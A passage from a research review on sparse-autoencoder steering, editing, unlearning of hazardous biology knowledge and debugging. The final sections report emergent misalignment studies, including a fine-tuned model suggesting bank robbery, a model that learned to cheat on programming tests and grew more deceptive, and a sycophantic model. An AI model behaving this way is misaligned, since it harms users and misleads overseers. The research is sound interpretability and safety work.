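Steering beat prompting on five of the seven types while keeping the questions fluent. This is the best result for SAE steering among these studies, but the comparison favours steering in two ways. Morise reports the best result over many strengths for each type, chosen on the same 200 questions, whereas prompting had no equivalent setting. The model that graded the questions had also filtered the examples, so steering was directed towards the types as that model classified them. Prompting scored 26% on questions about scope, perhaps partly because "scope" meant different things in the prompt and in the grading. Steering's advantage was also less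 consistent on Llama 3.1 8B, where prompting reached 86% on questions about causes and steering only 44%.

In a second experiment, Morise used the same approach to steer Llama away from harmful answers. Of the ten most influential units, four were active on safety-related content or on phrases that accept or refuse a request. The other six were active mostly on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Someone searching unit names for "safety" would probably not have chosen those six.

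### Correcting missed medical hazards

In all these tests, researchers push the model towards a concept they have chosen. Correcting mistakes is harder because the intervention should not change answers that are already right. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with medical triage, where the model has to recognise whether a patient's message describes something dangerous.

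Basu and colleagues tested two language models on 400 medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors decided the right answer for each case. Steerling-8B, which has a built-in concept layer that Basu and colleagues describe as holding 33,732 supervised medical concepts, recognised 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, recognised 65.

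For Steerling-8B, they chose the 20 concepts whose values differed most between the hazards the model caught and those it missed, and set them to fixed values. For Qwen, they trained an SAE and clamped the 20 units most associated with hazards. They also tried a supervised direction, the difference between Qwen's average activations on the hazards it caught and on those it missed. The Steerling-8B results cover only the 132 hazards that a doctor wrote for the study.

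| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set high within their usual range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE units clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: supervised direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
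| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: supervised direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts introduced more errors than it fixed and worked no better than changing random concepts. Setting the hazard concepts to zero also corrected some misses, which is strange because it should make the model less alert to hazards.

Chance may explain both results. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling and mention turning it off only for some of the Qwen experiments. If Steerling-8B was still sampling, even a tiny change could alter its answer. It recognised 36% of these hazards at baseline. If every hazard had the same 36% chance of being recognised, asking again would correct 36% of the misses and turn 64% of the correct detections into misses. Changing random concepts corrected 31% of the misses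 and turned 62% of the correct detections into misses. None of the eight conditions reran the model without an intervention, which would have tested this explanation.

The chosen concepts had nearly the same average value on the hazards the model caught (0.053) as on those it missed (0.051), so copying the values from successful cases changed almost nothing. These concepts were supervised, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that a model learns on its own.

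The SAE result does concern learned concepts, but the SAE was weak. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 units on activations from 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per unit. Morise used 77 million activation vectors for an SAE with four times as many units. About 1,455 of the triage SAE's units were active on a typical token, compared with a few dozen in many of the SAEs described earlier, so clamping 20 units may have made little difference. The clamps were also mild, setting each unit to its average value on the hazards Qwen had caught, or to twice that, whereas Wu and colleagues set their strengths relative to each unit's maximum.

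Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing a single layer along the supervised direction did alter Qwen's answers, so compensation can't be the whole explanation. When neither the chosen units nor random ones change a single answer, the intervention may have been too weak.

The supervised direction at strength 10 did best, correcting 15 more answers than it broke. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the direction came from the same cases used to test it. The count also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so it doesn't show whether the model began raising false alarms.

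#### Did Qwen know the answers?

The study's title refers to a gap between what a model represents and what it does. A probe on Qwen's activations scored 98.2% at separating hazards from harmless cases, on the same detection measure as in AxBench, but in its answers Qwen identified only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The first is how well the probe ranks pairs of cases, and the second is the share of hazards that Qwen reports.

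Much of the gap also comes from how they scored Qwen's answers. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search showed that Qwen had recognised 73% of the hazards. About half of the 79 answers counted as misses were therefore already right, so an intervention could not have corrected them.

The probe's score may be inflated too. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's writing from real messages would already score about 83%. The probe also scored 96% at Qwen's first layer, before the model does much processing, so much of the information may be in the choice of words. The study shows that hazards are easy to read from Qwen's activations, but not that Qwen infers the danger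 and then fails to use it in its response.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful studies used tags, example texts or a trial run of each unit, not just automatic descriptions, to choose which units to steer with. AxBench relied on descriptions and got poor results. Choosing units that detected the concept well was not enough either. Steering with an SAE will therefore probably require some labels, or at least some test outputs, even though the SAE was trained without labels.

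Most of the successes also involved adding something easy to recognise, such as a topic or a type of question. In those tasks, the same push is right for every input. If the goal is to make the model mention dinosaurs, for example, it should do so whatever the instruction. In triage, the right change depends on the case. A constant push towards "hazard" can correct a missed allergic reaction, but it can also make the model treat a routine prescription request as an emergency. Success at adding a topic is therefore weak evidence that a unit can correct a model's mistakes.

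Small technical choices can also make a concept look impossible to steer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) shows this with supervised directions for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier methods took these directions from the activations at one fixed token near the end of the prompt. Across four choices of that token, the share of fear concepts (such as a fear of marriage) that could be steered ranged from 9% to 75%. The new method instead uses, at each layer, the token that attends most to the words introducing the concept. This and two other changes raised the success rate over all 512 concepts from less than 50% to about 95%. A single failed set-up, such as the triage SAE, is therefore poor evidence that a concept can't be steered.

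But an intervention with a high success rate may still have side effects that the test doesn't measure. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving a model's general abilities, preserving behaviour closely related to the target, and preserving that behaviour when the inputs change. AxBench checks fluency and relevance, which are only part of a model's general abilities. Anthropic's test of opinions on immigration covers some closely related behaviour, and it showed that the pro-life unit does more than its name implies.

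## Can learned concepts be used to edit a model for good?

Unlike the interventions described so far, a model edit applies to every later input. Nobody has to choose a value for each photograph, but the edit has to be right for inputs that the person making it has never seen, including many that the model already handles well.

### Three places to make an edit

Researchers have made lasting edits in three places, and each requires different knowledge about the unit.

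| Place | What the edit changes | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from concepts to classes | How much a unit counts towards a class | Which inputs activate the unit, and whether it should count for that class |
| The network's own weights | What the inner layers compute | Which weights produce the concept, and what else depends on them |
| A permanent filter on a unit | The unit's value, on every run | When the encoder activates the unit, and what its decoder direction does to later layers |

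For example, raising the weight from the "red shoulder patch" unit to "red-winged blackbird" helps if the unit responds only to red patches. If it also responds to reeds, the edit will raise the "red-winged blackbird" score for every bird among reeds.

A permanent filter is a clamp that stays on, so the SAE must remain attached to the model. The filter does nothing on inputs where the encoder misses the concept, as the "starts with S" unit misses "short". If the network's weights are edited instead, the model doesn't need the SAE when it runs, because the SAE only guides the edit. But many weights may contribute to a concept, and those weights may also serve other purposes.

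### Pruning named concepts

The best evidence that people can make lasting edits to a model comes from named concepts. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts with a trained image classifier and represents each named concept as a direction in the classifier's activations. It then trains a small linear classifier on how far each image lies along those directions. In the paper's user study, CLIP's text encoder produced each direction from the concept's name.

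In each of the study's nine tasks, one class appeared with a misleading feature during training. For example, every training photo of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photos of keyboards did not. Thirty volunteers from machine learning saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to remove, which meant setting their weights to zero. They didn't know what the misleading feature was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per task and took 34 seconds.

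| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by the volunteers | 71.9% |
| Best concepts removed, chosen with test-domain images | 74.0% |
| Retraining on test-domain images | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across tasks, but only eight improved it in every task. Removing the same number of concepts at random made the model slightly worse, so the volunteers' choices mattered. The interface helped them by showing which class to repair. The results cover only that class, so they don't show whether the edits harmed the others.

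In a separate experiment, where the researchers knew the false companion, removing its weight raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights as well raised it to 75.0%. To see why scaling can help, suppose "keyboard" has weights of 3 for cats, 2 for keys and 1 for desks, and a photograph has values of 0, 0.9 and 0.5 for these concepts. The score is 2.3, and removing the cat weight doesn't change it because the cat value is 0. Doubling the other two weights restores the original total weight of 6 and raises the score to 4.6.

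The study sets a useful standard for learned concepts. People chose the edits from names alone, without seeing images from the new setting, and did better than chance.

### Letting a vision-language model propose the weights

UCBM, the classifier built on concepts that CRAFT extracts, has a similar final layer, but its units have no names. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to propose weight changes that would correct a mistake without affecting other images. The prompt included the misclassified photograph, the right class, and the five concepts that contributed most to the right class and to the wrong one.

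Their 2024 version includes a full prompt in which the model has mistaken an electric ray for a stingray, scoring stingray at 1.97 and electric ray at 1.65. Schrodi and colleagues had named the concepts by hand, although one of the seven in the prompt is labeled only with a question mark. "Blue dotted ray skin" has a value of 2.45 and a weight of 0.36 for "electric ray". Raising that weight by 0.14 would add 0.34 to the electric ray score and correct the mistake. It would also add 0.34 to the electric ray score of any stingray with equally blue, dotted skin, so the model would misclassify such a stingray if its stingray score had been ahead by less than 0.34.

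GPT-4o's proposals were sometimes too strong in this way. The researchers therefore searched ImageNet's training images for the best fraction of each change to apply, from none to all of it. They report three corrected mistakes:

| Mistake | Proposed changes | Fraction applied | Test accuracy (79.322% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle seen as volcano | +0.056 for turtle; −0.01 for volcano | 0.75; 0 | 79.322% |
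| Tench seen as eel | +0.125 for tench | 0.5 | 79.328% |
| Flamingo seen as goose | +0.06 for flamingo; −0.01 for goose | 0.5; 0 | 79.326% |

Out of 50,000 test images, the net gains are zero, three and two images. The edits therefore did almost no harm to accuracy, but they also did little beyond fixing the chosen photographs. If the turtle is one of the test images, correcting it must have made the model get another one wrong. The model still gets more than 10,000 test images wrong, and three successes are too few to show how often the method fails.

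This falls well short of the standard the volunteers set. GPT-4o had the right answer, the search needed a large labelled dataset, and Schrodi and colleagues report no comparison with random changes. Still, the result shows that the weights on learned concepts can be adjusted finely enough to correct a mistake without obvious damage.

### Turning SAE units into weight edits

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits an image classifier that has no concept layer. An SAE learns units from the last inner layer, and the edit changes the weights between that layer and the classes. To suppress a unit, Flovik multiplies the weight from activation j to each class by

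max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where cⱼ is entry j of the unit's decoder direction and α is the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the unit instead. The edited model runs without the SAE.

The multiplier is the same for every class, so the edit shrinks the weights from whichever activations the unit uses, whatever else those activations are used for. Suppose the unit's direction is (0.6, −0.8) and α is 1. The weights from the two activations shrink to 0.4 and 0.2 times their old values. An image with activations (0.8, 0.6) contains none of this unit, because the two directions are at right angles. But for a class with weights (0.8, 0.6), the image's score would still fall from 1 to 0.33. With 512 activations, as in Flovik's main model, units can overlap much less than in this example.

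On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, suppressing the main unit for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. On CIFAR-100, suppressing a unit for aquarium fish also worked, but strong edits changed accuracy on other classes more than on Imagenette. The units there were also less specific, and one was strongly active for the "baby", "boy" and "girl" classes.

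Making a classifier stop recognising churches is an easy test, because lowering that class's score directly is enough. Steering with the same SAE unit worked about as well, as did an adapted version of ROME, a method for rewriting facts in language models. Suppressing a unit for towers, which was active on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps, was more informative. It lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches almost unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. Someone who knew only the unit's name would probably have expected accuracy on churches to fall most.

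### Removing knowledge with a filter

For language models, most attempts at lasting edits with SAEs try to remove knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To make lucky guesses unlikely, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the four options in all 24 possible orders. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 questions.

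One unit was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers clamped it wherever it was active and asked the model a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the unit at zero, the model still gave the right answer with probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they clamped the unit to about −20, where the model got 19 of the 24 orders wrong. This fits the earlier example of overlapping units, where removing a concept completely also required a negative value. Even at −30, the model did no worse on unrelated questions.

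Removing a whole topic took more units and caused more damage. On Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10 to 50 units that were often active on hazardous text and rarely on ordinary text. They compared this with RMU, which fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations. Clamping could remove about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU. It did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text.

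A filter like this may disrupt the model's answers without removing the concept. The encoder would detect the topic, and a large push in any direction would then disrupt the answer. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the same encoder units but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen units. The filter then removed much less knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, so the directions mattered there, but on the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well.

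The number of units in the SAE also seems to matter. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models about fictional authors and then weakened the units most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, the rise in the model's loss on that author divided by the rise on the others.

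| Units in the SAE | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| About 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

In the larger models, bigger SAEs gave more selective filters. Hatua and colleagues link this to these SAEs having fewer units active on both groups of authors.

Better reconstruction may explain part of the gain. The filtered model runs on the SAE's output but is compared with the original model, so reconstruction errors can add to the loss on both the target author and the others. Suppose weakening the units adds 0.5 to the loss on the target author and 0.05 on the others. If poor reconstruction adds 0.4 to each, selectivity is 0.9/0.45 = 2. If a better SAE adds only 0.05 to each, selectivity is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5, even though weakening the units had the same effect.

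A filter's success also depends on the SAE's training data. *SAeUron* (2025) removes artistic styles from an image generator. In one test, its SAE was trained on only half of the styles, and the filter succeeded 99.8% of the time on those styles and 51% on the rest.

Even a selective filter leaves the knowledge in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) adds that leaving the weights unchanged limits resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A filter is therefore better suited to a model that people can reach only through a company's servers.

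### Writing the removal into the weights

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use SAE units to decide what to remove and then train the model's own weights to remove it. They select units that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on related harmless text. LoRA fine-tuning then adjusts the model to satisfy three aims:

- **Forgetting:** the chosen units should have low values on hazardous text.
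- **Retention:** activations on harmless text should stay close to those of the original model.
- **Coherence:** the final layer's activations on a small set of sentences about the topic should also stay close to the original.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, and fluency is scored from 0 to 2.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency on the topic |
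|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU and kept more of the related knowledge, though the model wrote noticeably less fluently about biology. The results were weaker for hacking knowledge. On Gemma 2 2B, which had little hacking knowledge to lose, accuracy on hacking questions fell only from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the overall score, which combines forgetting with the other measures, was lower than the unedited model's.

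The researchers didn't choose units by their names, which would have misled them. Neuronpedia's descriptions link one of the chosen Gemma units to flowers and another to financial crises, but the first was also active on text about how viruses replicate, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism.

Low values on the chosen units don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model could reduce the loss by representing the same information in directions those units don't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain and that they have not established how well the edit resists deliberate attempts to extract it.

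*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) edits the weights without this kind of training. Its method, PISCES, works on the vectors that a language model's MLP layers add to the residual stream. It passes each vector through an SAE as if it were a set of activations, alters the units for a concept such as Harry Potter, and converts the result back into a weight vector. Whoever edits the model has to know which units represent the concept, and the SAE has to work as well on weights as it does on activations.

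It is hard to say whether filters or weight changes work better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against ranking them against each other when they were tested differently. A filter can be switched on only for relevant inputs. Changing the weights removes the need for a filter, but it may damage other knowledge, and further training may undo it.

### Locating a fact and changing it

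Methods like PISCES look for where a model represents something and edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this is good advice for facts. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and located each one by causal tracing:

1. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.92.
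2. They add noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then used ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

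Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. Results varied more in these tests, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained.

Their explanation is that many layers could store the same fact. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This can change the model's answer without removing the knowledge, because the original information can remain in other layers.

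The study concerns single facts and whole layers, so it doesn't show that SAE units are poor guides to editing concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats erasing a concept and editing a fact as different tasks with different targets. Still, Arad and colleagues found a similar pattern in steering, where the units that best detected a concept were often not the ones that produced it.

Later evidence only partly answers the question. Hatua and colleagues found that the choice of layer strongly affected their filters, but they found no pattern across models that could guide that choice. Farrell and colleagues' test with random directions gave opposite results for two models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, cites one paper that proposes locating mechanisms to make unlearning more robust and another that examines whether localization informs unlearning at all. For now, evidence that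 a unit represents a concept is a reason to try an edit there, but only testing the edited model can show whether it was the right place.

### Why a small final classifier is easier to edit

With a linear final classifier, a researcher can calculate the effect of an edit in advance. Changing the weight between a concept and a class by 0.14 changes that class's score by 0.14 times the concept's value on every image, and doesn't change the other classes' scores. In UCBM, the edit has no effect on images where the selector has set the concept to zero. A researcher can also save the concept values for a whole dataset and test thousands of edits without running the deep network again.

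The effect of editing a concept in an inner layer varies with context, as in steering, and the model may have other routes to the same information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added one such route, a second classifier that reads the original activations directly, to recover accuracy that the concepts had lost. When they removed a concept known to be a spurious cue and rescaled the weights, the gain was 9.3 percentage points without the second classifier but 5.8 with it, probably because the second classifier still used the same cue. In the user study, however, the gain was nearly as large with the second classifier (9.4 points) as without it (9.9).

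This kind of editing is easy but limited. New weights can't make an encoder detect a concept it misses or separate two concepts that share a unit. They also don't erase anything the network has learned. That matters little for classifying birds correctly, but it means this kind of edit can't remove dangerous knowledge.

### What a retrained encoder does to a saved edit

A saved edit might raise the weight from unit 15 to "electric ray" by 0.14. If someone retrains the encoder, unit 15 may represent something else, and the concept may have no matching unit, since many units don't recur across runs. Even a perfect match can have a different scale, and if the new unit's values are twice as large, the saved change has twice the effect. A permanent filter has the same problem because it also refers to a unit by number.

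Flovik's experiments suggest a way to carry an edit over from one SAE to another. He trained ten SAEs on the same classifier with different random seeds, and each learned different units. In each one, he suppressed the unit most active for churches, and the effect on accuracy was nearly identical every time. The rule for choosing the unit was therefore more useful to save than the unit's number. But the rule relied on class labels, which nobody has for most of the concepts an SAE finds.

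Edits to the network's own weights survive a new SAE, because the edited model no longer uses one, but they don't carry over to a retrained network. When Flovik retrained the image classifier, different classes became hard to suppress. With training batches of 8 to 16 images, he could suppress every class, but with batches of 64 to 128 he could fully suppress only some of them. Anyone who updates the underlying model will probably need to choose the strength of each edit again and repeat the tests for side effects.

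## Can learned concepts be used to find and fix a model's faults?

Debugging starts before anyone knows what to edit, when a model makes mistakes and nobody knows why. A unit can help someone find the cause even if it is too unreliable to use for the repair. Suppose a bird classifier relies on reeds, and a unit for reeds is active in only 40 of the 100 photographs that show them. Those 40 are enough to make someone suspect the reeds, but setting the unit to zero would change nothing in the other 60.

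### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, use this difference to argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be ordinary. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know whether it makes people click on a headline.

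Their evidence on known concepts comes mainly from two large evaluations. In AxBench, prompting steered the model better than SAEs did. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on an SAE's code did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. This is unsurprising, because the encoder computes the code from the activations, so the code can't contain information that the activations lack.

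Their main example of finding unknown concepts is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors representing news headlines, picked the units that best predicted how much attention a headline got, and had a language model describe those units. More of its hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or simply asking a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. SAEs also showed that in the human ratings developers use to train chat models, toxic answers often won and answers that stressed environmental sustainability often lost. Developers might not have thought to check for these patterns before training a model on those ratings.

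Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the SAE unit is still used after the concept has been found. Once the concept has a name, people can label the data for it directly and stop using the unit. For example, if researchers suspect from a unit that a classifier relies on reeds, they can sort the photographs by hand and compare the error rates. A bad unit then wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Steering and detection keep using the unit, so the result is wrong wherever the unit fails to match the concept.

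Checking leads on new data works well against false ones. An SAE with 16,000 units gives 16,000 hypotheses to test, and about 800 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all of them were worthless. But checking doesn't help with missed leads, because if the SAE has no unit for the cause of a fault, there is nothing to check. This can easily happen, as with the unit for Supreme Court citations that appeared in only one of two SAEs.

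Peng, Movva and colleagues also distinguish too sharply between known and unknown concepts. They cite good results on known concepts, including the filters that remove artistic styles and the steering tests that select units by their output. A fault also becomes known once someone finds it, so by their own reasoning an SAE may then be the wrong tool for repairing it.

### When a unit learns the false cue

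Unsupervised concepts can reveal a dataset's false cues because training favors any concept that improves prediction, including those cues. If most photographs of people stopping a car also show a busy street, a unit for busy streets helps predict "stop". In an example from Sinha and Zhang, background features dominated the concepts learned by a model trained on dash-camera images, and the model ignored red lights.

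The example comes from *C-SENN* by Sawada and Nakamura (2022), who make the milder claim that an earlier model's concepts were hard to interpret. That model was a version of SENN, slimmed down to handle larger images. Their dataset has 16,802 training images, each labelled with the actions open to the driver (go forward, stop, turn right or turn left). Each image also has 21 human concept labels, such as "green light", which they didn't use for training.

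To draw the units towards objects, Sawada and Nakamura ran an object detector over each image and replaced everything outside the detected objects, apart from a small margin, with white noise. Training then pushed each unit to have a similar value on the original and masked images, which a unit that depends on scenery can't do. Training also used a contrastive loss, as BotCL later did, and a penalty that kept different units from duplicating each other. The saliency maps now showed a unit that responded to a traffic signal. The model's average F1 over the four actions rose from 0.539 to 0.618, slightly above the 0.610 of a CBM trained on the human labels.

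This repair was partly supervised, since people had labelled objects to train the detector. The units had little correlation with the 21 human labels and were not concepts a driver would name. Some responded to the right-hand side of every object, others to the bottom of every object, and many covered several kinds of object at once. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such units might offer new insights, which is possible, but nobody could use a unit that responds to the right-hand side of objects to tell the model that a light is red.

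A saliency map can therefore expose a fault that deleting units won't fix. For example, it may show an engineer that a unit depends on scenery. If no unit represents traffic lights, deleting the scenery unit leaves the model with even less information. If one unit responds to both scenery and traffic lights, deleting it removes the useful cue along with the false one.

### Deleting what people judge irrelevant

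Deletion has a better chance when the model already represents the right cue and merely prefers the wrong one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created such a case with short professional biographies. The task was to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier could get perfect marks by predicting gender, and no example in the data would count against it. Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

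1. Find the SAE units that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those units still off.

The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with SAEs on several parts of every layer. Testing each unit separately would have taken too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of switching a unit off by multiplying its value by the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error changes with that value. This left 67 units. The researchers judged each one by the texts that activated it, which are evidence about its encoder direction, and by the words that became more or less likely without it, which are evidence about its decoder direction. They judged 55 of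 the 67 irrelevant, including units that promote words associated with women.

The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
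| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE units deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing the units by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better on the worst group. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies each text by its similarity to a list of named concepts, came fairly close. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

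Surprisingly, retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies reduced the match with gender further, from 54% to 52%, even though the classifier could have found another way to infer gender. Switching off 55 units had also removed some information about the profession, and retraining let the classifier make better use of what remained.

These results are excellent, but the setting was favourable. The researchers who judged the units knew to look for gender because they had built the dataset around it, whereas the volunteers who pruned named concepts were not told the false cue. The main comparison also lacks a run that deletes 55 of the 67 units at random. Such a run would have been easy to add, though random deletion seems unlikely to do as well, given how precisely SHIFT removed gender while keeping profession.

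### Units behind broad misbehaviour

Faults are hardest to anticipate when they appear in tasks unrelated to the training that caused them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

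To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million units trained on the original GPT-4o base model. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour and ranked the units by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 units and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They tried each of these at 15 strengths and used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Turning up the ten units that stood out made the original model misaligned, and turning them down made the misaligned models behave better.

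The researchers worked out what the units represented only at this point. The strongest unit was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play a character without rules. They called it the "toxic persona". Six of the others were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

This suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. A model can learn to give bad car advice by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice about everything. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by turning up the toxic persona unit in the original model, without fine-tuning it. The model's loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the unit is therefore one way that fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss.

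#### An early warning

Activity in the toxic persona unit also pointed to problems that the ordinary misalignment test missed. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but the unit was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The unit was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero for misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

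Wang and colleagues started from a fault they already knew about and had prompts that reliably produced it. As a harder test, they ranked the units using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona unit ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three clearest sarcasm units were also in the top 100, so someone reading through the list might well have noticed them. Two of the ten units fell outside the top 1,000. The researchers also point out that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which makes the important changes easier to spot than they would be after months of varied training.

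A monitor built to detect one fault can also miss another. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers sometimes made it rambling and mildly malicious, yet the toxic persona unit was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different problem.

#### Looking for what caused an answer

Comparing activations has two weaknesses. It needs a healthy version of the model, and the units that change most need not be the ones that cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both by comparing good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompt. For each unit, they estimate how much less likely an answer would become if the activations lay only an average distance along the unit's decoder direction:

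attribution = −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

Here **d** is the decoder direction, **a** the activations for the prompt, **ā** the average activations over many prompts, and **g** the gradient of the loss on that answer. Suppose the activations have a value of 3 along the direction, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each further unit along it. The attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Another direction might have a steeper slope of 0.5, but if the activations along it equal the average, its attribution is zero, because it did not help produce this answer even though it could have.

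They took the 100 units whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers and steered with each of them. In a model with emergent misalignment, tested with 35 pairs of answers, more of these units controlled the misbehaviour than in a top 100 chosen by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, tested with 148 pairs. In both models, many of the units had effects outside the typical range for random units.

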